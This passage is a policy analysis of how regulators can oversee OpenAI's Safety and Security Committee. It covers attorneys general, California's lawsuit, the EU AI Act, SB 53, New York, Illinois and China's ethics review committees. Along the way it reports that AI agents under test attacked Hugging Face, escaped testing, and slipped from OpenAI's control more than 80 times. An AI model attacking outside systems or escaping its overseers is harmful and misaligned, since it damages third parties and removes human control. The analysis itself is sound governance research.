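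Under Section 284, Jennings can also take the much harsher step of asking the court to revoke a corporation's charter if it abuses its powers. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. OpenAI would have little reason to fear that Delaware would dissolve the Foundation over one disputed release, because the penalty would be far out of proportion to the offence. Television stations similarly doubt that they will lose their licences for ordinary offences.

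To stop a launch only days away, an attorney general would do better to seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The attorney general would need persuasive evidence at short notice, most of it from the company's own records. *Not For Private Gain* argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC failed to stop a dangerous release "for commercial reasons", but that motive would be difficult to prove. Even if a court eventually removed a member of the Foundation's board, the remaining directors would normally still decide who sat on the SSC.

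### What is known about the committee's work

The best public evidence that the SSC has influenced releases is Kolter's May 2026 testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's questions or requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

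Kolter's testimony is evidence of one of the four signs of deliberation, an outcome that could have changed, because at least two launch dates moved. It also suggests that members do not always accept the information they first receive. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for delays that managers could easily accept. The passages that Not For Private Gain quotes do not identify the models, the length of the delays or the committee's reasons, or show whether the delays came before or after the MOU. Without knowing the order, we cannot treat them as evidence that the attorneys general made the committee bolder.

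The SSC may not have enough help to examine a model on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive either, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

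This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the company could be lending staff to the SSC without announcing it. Clause 13 of the MOU requires the company to provide the nonprofit with the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. But an employee on loan would be checking the work of colleagues they would later rejoin.

The two boards also overlap heavily. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The overlap continued when David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain notes that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit's main sanction against the company is to remove the company's directors, but most of the nonprofit directors would be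 voting on themselves or their colleagues.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest in growth, because it will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Clause 8 should prevent the company's directors from taking such gains into account in safety decisions, but a charity with a very large stake in the company may easily come to believe that the company's success and the mission are the same thing.

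### The second director and the first annual report

OpenAI found a second nonprofit-only director in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he would sit on both boards, which would have disqualified him as a nonprofit-only director.

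That appears to satisfy Delaware's version of the commitment. It also satisfies California's unless "current" meant a director already in office when OpenAI signed. Bonta could argue that it did, but this would be odd, since someone who has never served on the company's board is arguably more independent than a director who steps down from it. Christiano also brings technical knowledge that the committee can use without borrowing staff.

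Clause 17 separately requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which puts the first deadline around 28 October 2026. No report had appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain published its review, and whether OpenAI met the deadline remains unconfirmed. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had, and how the company told the committee about incidents. Clause 17 does not specifically require any of this, so OpenAI could publish on time without including it.

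### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a difficult case for the SSC because the agents were running on experimental models inside the company, and the committee's clearest power, halting a release, applies at a later stage. The SSC also oversees safety practices in "model development", but it isn't clear whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval for the tests.

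According to Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's employees had already linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Nothing public shows whether anyone told the SSC. If nobody did, the committee had no chance to use its authority when it could have been most useful. If someone did, the members would have to explain why they let the evaluation continue.

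OpenAI later announced that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation into the incident. The committee has the authority to do this, and Not For Private Gain considered it appropriate. However, a full investigation would also have to examine what the SSC knew beforehand and whether its own oversight had failed, which would be awkward for its members to supervise.

Fifteen states, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. California and Delaware did not sign. The states asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and "cease and desist" from the tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Despite that wording, the letter was only a recommendation because no court had backed it.

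Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it was slowing its model training and would adopt new safeguards. The letter could explain the slowdown, but so could the attack, which had embarrassed the company, or OpenAI's preliminary finding by then that Astra, its next major model, might have critical cyber capabilities. The public evidence is not enough to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

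Florida, one of the fifteen, had already sued OpenAI over other matters. Its attorney general brought that case under the state's consumer-protection law, which allows the office to seek an injunction, and named the nonprofit Foundation as well as the company. Like California later, Florida needed no authority over the SSC to sue the Foundation.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on 30 September. This was a stronger measure than the meetings in the MOU, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times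 during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisance. It does not cite charity law or SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. In the opening statement of his case, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, but he does not mention the MOU or the SSC.

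Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and public nuisance. He is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalties would total only $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, but much more if the judge counted every misled customer. The orders would matter more to OpenAI because they could change how it tests models. The relief Xinhua describes would not change the SSC's membership or powers.

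Bonta had practical reasons to leave charity law aside. To win a case about the SSC, he might first have to argue about which state's law governs its members, then prove why they acted as they did. A consumer-protection case avoids both problems, since he can concentrate on what OpenAI did and what it told the public. Consumer-protection law also applies to developers that have no nonprofit or safety committee. But he could win such a case without finding out whether the SSC had been doing its job.

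The lawsuit also makes California's threats more credible. The state benefits financially from OpenAI. Budget projections cited by the Los Angeles Times indicate that AI investment helped to turn the state's deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The MOU itself praises OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue. A company might therefore reasonably have doubted, before the lawsuit, that Bonta would risk a confrontation. But he has shown only that he will sue over testing and public statements. No attorney general has yet tried to remove an SSC member or overturn one of the committee's decisions.

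OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers have had similar incidents, which supports his first point, but that would not excuse misleading statements if Bonta can prove them. The dispute about cooperation should be easier to settle, because a judge can compare the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over.

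On 22 November Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter but did not announce any action against the committee. Reuters covered the newsletter in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, had earlier called on him to revisit the MOU and assess whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight.

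The lawsuit might eventually give Bonta evidence for such a review. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and the Foundation is a defendant, so he could ask for the SSC's minutes and the reports it received before July. OpenAI would probably resist handing over some of them. If the records showed that members knew about earlier incidents and let testing continue in order to meet a launch date, he could start building a case under clause 8. If they showed that nobody had told the committee, he would have reason to ask for better reporting to the SSC rather than new members.

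## Frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States

Bonta sued OpenAI under general laws on business practices and nuisance. The European Union and several American states also have laws written specifically for frontier AI. These laws can help a regulator find out how a developer's safety committee reached a decision, but they are much less useful for changing the committee because they mostly regulate models and published safety plans. The EU's AI Act is the strongest of them. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine a developer or have a model withdrawn, but it does not let the Commission appoint or remove committee members.

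Suppose none of the five committee members in the earlier example had opened the safety report before they met on Thursday and approved Monday's launch. One way to compare the laws is by what each could do about such a committee.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause harm across the EU. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises them. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later.

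The table summarises those powers, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission or its AI Office can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information needed to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
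| 93(1) | Request that the provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 93(3) | Make a provider's own commitments binding | The provider offered them during a structured dialogue |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

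The Commission can fine a provider that fails to supply information, give access to a model or carry out a measure when requested, so these requests are closer to orders than to recommendations. Before making each kind of request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and refusing to join one is not among the grounds for a fine.

Article 91 reaches the committee most directly. The AI Office could ask for the minutes of the Thursday meeting and the email that delivered the report, if it could explain why it needed them to assess compliance. The company could object that the Act regulates how it manages risk rather than its meetings. That objection would be weaker if the company had told the AI Office that the committee's review was one of its safeguards.

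An evaluation under Article 92 examines the model, so it would not show whether anyone had read the report. But before the evaluation, the AI Office can hold a dialogue with the developer about "internal safeguards" and "other internal procedures", which plausibly include a safety committee. The office can also access the model through its programming interface or source code. Draft procedural rules would extend this access to model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

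Under the first ground in Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To request better risk management, the Commission would probably have to use the second ground, which requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It could not use that ground against a badly run safety committee if the model the committee approved was safe.

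The Commission could still argue that the company had breached Article 55 and fine it directly under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But Article 55 contains nothing about committees, so the Commission would have to show that the unread report made the company's risk assessment inadequate. The company could reply that its technical staff had assessed the risks properly before the committee met. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

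Binding commitments are the most promising way to change how a committee works. The company might offer to give members ten days to review each report and to record their reasons, and the Commission could make the offer binding and close the case. The provision covers commitments "to address a systemic risk", so the company and the Commission would need to connect the committee's procedure to a particular risk. Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission might argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure.

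The company would make this offer while facing a possible fine or recall, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Under the formula used earlier, a developer facing a €600 million fine would accept a delay that cost it a net €8 million if it thought the chance of the fine was above about 1.3%. But the threat only works if the Commission has a legal ground for the fine. A developer whose model was safe might reasonably think the chance was close to zero, even if its committee had been very careless.

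### What the Code of Practice asks of boards and committees

The AI Act contains little about internal governance. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which sets out the measures on safety and security. Companies that sign the Code can use it to help show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Other companies have to show compliance in some other way.

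Measure 8.1 asks companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among the board, executives, operational teams and any auditors. A company can assign oversight to a committee of the board or to a "suitable independent body". OpenAI's SSC might count as one. At least one senior executive who isn't responsible for research or product development must also monitor the risks, although small companies have a lighter version of this rule.

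The committee described in the Code oversees how the company manages risk. Under Measure 4.2, a company will go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the company decides who makes that determination. It could therefore follow the Code without giving the committee any say over individual releases.

The Code has better requirements for recording the reasons behind decisions. Before placing a model on the market, a company must prepare a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes how the company decided to proceed. The company must also keep track of "key decisions" in its risk management so it can show them to the AI Office. It may wait to compile these records until the office asks for them, so the office should request documents written when the decisions were made as well as a summary written later.

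Dissent gets less protection. Measure 8.3 calls on companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible indicators, such as letting people challenge decisions, not retaliating against employees who inform the authorities, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Survey results could help the AI Office interpret a committee meeting where nobody objected, since employees may admit in a survey that they were afraid to. But these indicators are only examples of good practice, and none of them requires a committee to invite objections before it votes.

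The Code also sets no minimum time for reading a report. Under Measure 8.2, the company should give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A report delivered at eleven at night arguably doesn't give members useful access, but a company could say that they were free to ask for more time.

A company's safety framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to proceed. The company must then state in its Model Report whether such input informed its decision about that model. If the AI Office had recommended a delay, the company would have to disclose whether the advice played a part. This falls short of a duty to respond, because the company could write "no" without explaining why.

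### The unread report in Brussels

The AI Office would probably learn about the Thursday meeting too late to affect Monday's launch. Signatories have to provide the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, though a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer. In that case it must send an interim report without delay, including its account of how it decided to proceed. The company can launch without the office's approval or comments.

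Suppose the report states that the safety committee "reviewed the evaluation results and approved the release". An official who doubted this could ask for the minutes and for when members received the results. If the company repeated a misleading claim in its answer, the Commission could fine it for the answer without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Companies therefore have a good reason to describe their committees accurately once the office asks about them.

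An honest company would be harder to punish. It might answer that nobody on the committee had read the report, but that a team of 30 safety researchers had written it and found the risks acceptable. If the Commission's own evaluation agreed with the researchers, the Commission would have little basis for requesting risk-reduction measures. It could use a structured dialogue to suggest improvements to the committee's meetings, but the company could decline. If the evaluation found a serious danger, the Commission could demand new safeguards or a recall, perhaps without needing to find out why the committee had missed the problem.

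Regulators can therefore use these powers to catch a dangerous model that a weak committee let through, but the powers do little about a weak committee that has not yet let one through. The AI Office could put more pressure on such a committee by asking every major provider the same questions about who reads what before a release. Even if the Office could not punish a poor answer, a company might improve a weak procedure rather than describe it in writing.

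### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the office's "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says those formal powers are designed to escalate in sequence. This sequence resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

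The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of the powers taking effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another covered copyright and training data. The Commission told reporters that it had contacted more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

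Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for some AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91 makes no such exception for providers of general-purpose models, who "shall supply" the information.

After AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer, the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes did not know what their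 own agents were doing. That would limit a safety committee too, since it can hardly review an incident that managers have not noticed.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. If a court accepted this, a committee that approved a reckless internal test might be outside the Act until the model escaped and affected that market. The Code covers development before release, but it only helps companies follow the Act and cannot extend it.

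By 4 December, the European Commission had used only the mildest of its formal powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson said that day that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although news reports in October had described an investigation. The reported questions concerned testing, monitoring and incidents rather than how a board or committee had reached a decision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

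Four months is too short to judge the AI Office. It may be collecting evidence before taking stronger action, as its policy suggests, or it may be reluctant to confront American companies while Washington accuses the EU of targeting them. The letters are consistent with either explanation, but the planned proceedings should be more informative, particularly if the Commission asks who approved the tests and what those people had read.

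### SB 53 and the promises a developer publishes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the framework must also cover the developer's "internal governance controls". The Act does not require a safety committee or specify who should sit on one. A developer could comply by making a single executive responsible for these controls and disclosing this in its framework.

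The framework also has to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Covering internal use matters for a safety committee because that use can begin months before a public release. Developers must also publish a summary of their assessments with a new model, although they can remove trade secrets and security details. An outsider may therefore learn that a committee exists and what it is supposed to do, but not what happened at a particular meeting.

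SB 53 has more force than an ordinary disclosure law because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with that framework. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives other examples of breaches, such as failing to update the framework or to report a critical safety incident. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public cannot sue over these breaches, although whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates.

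If the company in the example had written that its committee "will review the full evaluation report before approving a release", it would have broken its own framework, and Bonta could sue without showing that the model was dangerous. If it had written that the committee "will be briefed on evaluation results", the twenty-minute presentation would probably be enough to comply. Because the law doesn't penalize vague promises, a lawyer would advise the company to use the vaguer wording, and a developer that wants a stronger committee takes on more legal risk by describing it precisely.

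The penalty is also small. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would not justify a delay with a net cost of $8 million. It might still persuade a committee to read the report, since reading it costs much less than delaying. Bad publicity could add to the pressure, as could the internal channel that large developers must provide for anonymous concerns. Developers must share these concerns with officers and directors at least every quarter, so an employee who saw the committee approve a report it had not read could alert the board, though perhaps weeks after the launch.

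California's SB 53 does not let the state halt a release, attend meetings of a developer's safety committee or change the committee's members. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which learns about some failures but does not supervise the committee.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model acting on harmful goals of its own for any model at that level, and that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

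OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project did not find OpenAI's reading of the framework credible.

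If an internal committee at OpenAI had discussed the ambiguous sentence before the launch and recorded why it rejected the stricter reading, its minutes would be good evidence that the company had acted in good faith. An interpretation that first appeared after someone had noticed the missing safeguards would be much less convincing. SB 53 does not require a committee to make such a record, but a developer that expects to defend its framework in court has a reason to ask for one.

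It also shows how a company can reduce its exposure without changing its conduct. OpenAI could rewrite the sentence so that it clearly required less, publish the change with a justification, and release the next model in the same way. The public would be able to see the revision, but SB 53 would give a regulator no power to require the original safeguards.

### New York, Illinois and proposals for outside auditors

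New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but adds a dedicated supervisor. Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025 that an office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and report every year. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A permanent office could notice that a company's committee had approved eight releases in a row after meetings of less than an hour. An attorney general who investigates only after an incident would probably miss that pattern. The office could describe the pattern in an annual report, and the company might change its procedure to avoid embarrassment. The department that houses the office also supervises New York's banks and can take possession of a failing one, but RAISE gives the office no comparable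 power over an AI developer or its committee.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor is better placed than a regulator reading public documents to discover that the report went unread, because it can interview the five members and check when they received the file. But if the auditor only has to check whether the committee gave its approval, the words "release approved" are enough. It would need to check whether members had received the report in time and considered it. If the auditor was measuring the company against its own commitments, the developer's framework would have to require at least that much.

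Two Californian bills from 2025 also dealt with outside reviewers. One of them, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. A certifier could have refused to certify a company whose committee did not read the certifier's reports. The company would have lost this protection rather than paid a fine, which might have mattered more to it if it expected to be sued. However, certifiers might have competed for customers by asking less of them.

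AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would not have required anyone to audit a safety committee, but it would have made a dishonest audit riskier for the auditor, who might be tempted to overlook a committee's failure to read a report in order to be hired again the next year.

### The White House accord and federal powers

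At the federal level, the main document on internal oversight is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it has no legal force, it is a recommendation in the terms used here. If the Thursday committee belonged to a signatory, the government could complain that the company had broken its word, but it could not impose a fine or issue an order under the accord.

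The accord may have some influence, because these companies want good relations with the administration and critics can cite a public promise. That influence will be difficult to measure at a company that already had such a committee. OpenAI, for example, set up the SSC more than two years before it signed. Better evidence would be a change that the company had previously resisted, such as giving the auditor access to the committee's minutes.

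The US federal government has shown that it can act on models without going through a company's safety committee. *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "national security" reasons. A careful committee gives a company no extra protection from such an order, so companies may pay close attention to the department's views on a model but gain no obvious advantage from improving their own deliberation.

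A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Officials would then have their own evidence about the model and depend less on the company's report. But the programme would not examine the developer's safety committee, so a developer could comply even if the committee's members had read nothing.

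## China's ethics review committees inside AI companies

Chinese rules, unlike the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require some AI developers to have an internal safety body, called an ethics review committee. For certain high-risk projects, a government department has outside experts check the committee's approval. If the experts reject the project, the company cannot lawfully go ahead. But the rules do not let the department suspend the committee or replace its members, and there is little public evidence of how the committees or the experts have behaved.

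### Who needs a committee and how it votes

The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the general rules in autumn 2023, which took effect on 1 December. The rules cover companies, universities and hospitals, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titled *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Organisations working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI must set up an ethics review committee if their research involves "sensitive S&T ethics areas". The measures do not define this phrase, so a developer has some room to argue that its research is not sensitive. A company without a committee must commission an outside one if its work needs review.

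A committee has at least seven members, including technical specialists, experts in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the company. They serve renewable terms of up to five years. The measures do not specify how many members must be outsiders or who appoints the committee, so the company presumably chooses them. The company must ensure that the committee can work independently, but nothing specifically protects members from removal. The authorities can penalise a company for interfering with a review, which might deter a manager from dismissing someone who voted no.

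At least five members must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. If only five attend, approval requires four votes, so two members can block a project. For low-risk work, the chair can let two members decide, but the full procedure applies if they disagree, have doubts or oppose the work.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must give reasons for a refusal but not for an approval, which is usually the decision outsiders would most want explained. It must keep files that make its reviews "traceable", though the measures do not expressly require it to record votes or dissent. The minutes in the earlier example, which read "release approved", might therefore be enough if the files showed what the members had received.

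A company must apply for review before it starts the project, long before that Thursday meeting. This partly answers the worry that a committee reviewing only the release acts too late. After approval, the committee checks the project again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it. A launch does not automatically require a new review, but the project's leader must report any change that may have altered the risks. Local rules can go further, as in Chongqing, where 重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024) also covers the supply and use of AI.

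### How expert re-review works

Three kinds of AI project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

A chatbot with millions of users could plausibly belong in the second category, and software that drives a car in the third. None of the categories mentions help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are among the main dangers Western developers test for. A model with those abilities might need re-review only if it were also persuasive or highly autonomous.

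The company's committee reviews the project first. If it approves, the company applies for re-review, and a provincial authority or national ministry sets up a panel of at least five experts. The experts must declare any direct interest in the project, and members of the company's committee cannot serve on the panel. The panel receives the project plan and the committee's opinion, then considers whether the committee followed the law and assessed the risks adequately. It can also question the committee and the company's researchers, which gives it a good chance of finding out if nobody read an important report.

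The panel can only approve or disapprove the project, and two-thirds of all the experts must support its opinion. On a panel of five, a vote of three to two is not enough for either opinion. The measures do not explain what happens next, but the project would not have passed. The authority normally sends the result to the company within 30 days, so both reviews together could take about two months.

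The company's committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. This wording does not clearly make the opinion binding, but in practice a rejection binds the company, because the authorities can penalise it for starting one of these projects without passing re-review. It is less clear whether the committee could refuse a project the experts had approved. This seems unlikely to matter often, since the committee must already have approved the project once.

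The expert panel never sees projects that the committee refused, so re-review can correct a committee that is too lenient but not one that is too strict. The committee also decides whether a project belongs on the list of those that need re-review. Under commercial pressure, it could avoid the panel by deciding that a system was not "highly autonomous", although the company would risk a penalty if officials disagreed.

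Re-review applies to these projects even if the committee has done nothing wrong, so it is not a reserved power. A committee that expects experts to question its work may prepare more carefully, but it could also approve a doubtful project and leave the hard decision to the panel.

### The AI measures of 2026

The AI-specific measures published in draft in August 2025 are now in force. A reprint by 中国科学院物理研究所 (2026), a physics institute, dates the final text to 20 March 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) reports its release on 3 April. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is the lead agency, working with nine others. The measures keep the 2023 committee and re-review procedures but add AI criteria, such as whether users can intervene in a system's basic operation and whether its developer keeps logs detailed enough to trace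 what happened at each stage.

Several provisions changed between the draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and the final text.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final measures, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must set up a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that need one under the 2023 measures |
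| Risks the company must assess when applying | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from "expected application" |
| Outside service centres | Can review projects, and authorities can ask them to run re-reviews | Can do both, but not for the same project |
| Laws named as a basis for penalties | The law on scientific and technological progress | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

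Geopolitechs says every company developing AI must have a committee. That probably overstates the duty, because the final text refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive research and allows a company without a committee to use a service centre, a specialist review body that a local authority or ministry sets up within an existing organisation. The ban on a centre reviewing the same project twice is a sensible addition, since the centre would otherwise be checking its own work.

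The final text's wording on risks seems weaker than the draft's. The draft would have required a developer to consider how criminals might abuse its model, but under the final text the developer could describe only the uses it expects. A careful committee could still ask about criminal misuse, because it can request more material and must weigh the project's risks against its benefits.

Article 26, which was already in the draft, may also exempt many chatbots from expert re-review. A company can skip re-review if the government already registers or approves the activity under its rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and considers ethics when doing so. These rules overlap heavily with the public-opinion category. For example, recommendation services that can influence public opinion must already register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment,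 according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The industry ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (工业和信息化部科技司, 2026), presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

Officials would still examine an exempt service, but they might never look at how the company's committee reached its decision. According to Geopolitechs, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, which would give the committee's approval some weight in registration. The measures themselves do not contain that requirement.

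### Penalties and control of the committee

Under the 2023 measures, the authorities can punish a company for starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, or obtaining approval by fraud. They can also punish the committee or its members for falsifying materials to help the company, abusing their power or neglecting their duties. A member who approved a dangerous project without opening the file could plausibly be guilty of neglect. These penalties threaten individual members more directly than anything in the EU or American laws on frontier AI.

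Neither set of measures specifies fine amounts, and both leave penalties to other laws. Companies are mainly responsible for investigating their own ethics violations, but a higher authority takes over if the suspect is the company itself or one of the people in charge of it.

Neither text empowers regulators to suspend a committee, dismiss its members or appoint new ones. The 2023 measures allow "other measures" against a committee in accordance with the law, but an authority would need a power from another statute to take them. Officials know who sits on each committee because a company must register the committee's members and rules on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up. The company must also submit a report on the committee's work by the end of March each year.

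If a committee does not meet the requirements for a review, the company must send the project elsewhere, perhaps to a service centre under government supervision. This rule is the closest thing to a takeover in the measures. An official could use it to argue that an incompetent committee should stop reviewing advanced models. But the company chooses the replacement, and the measures do not specify who decides whether a committee is incompetent.

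The government has more influence over state-owned companies than over private ones. CSET notes that the State Council or Communist Party bodies appoint the leaders of the largest state-owned companies, known as "central enterprises". Officials unhappy with such a company's committee could pressure its leaders, who depend on the state for their jobs and could change the committee's members. With a private developer, officials would need other leverage, such as the company's need for permission to launch a service.

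### What is known about practice

The central government should have a fairly complete list of committees. 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于开展科技伦理管理信息登记的通知* (January 2024) notified organisations in Shanghai that the registration platform was open. There appears to be no published count of the AI companies on it.

There also appears to be no public total of AI re-reviews, and no published case in which experts rejected a project that a company's committee had approved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committees are careful, the experts are lenient, or few projects reach the experts.

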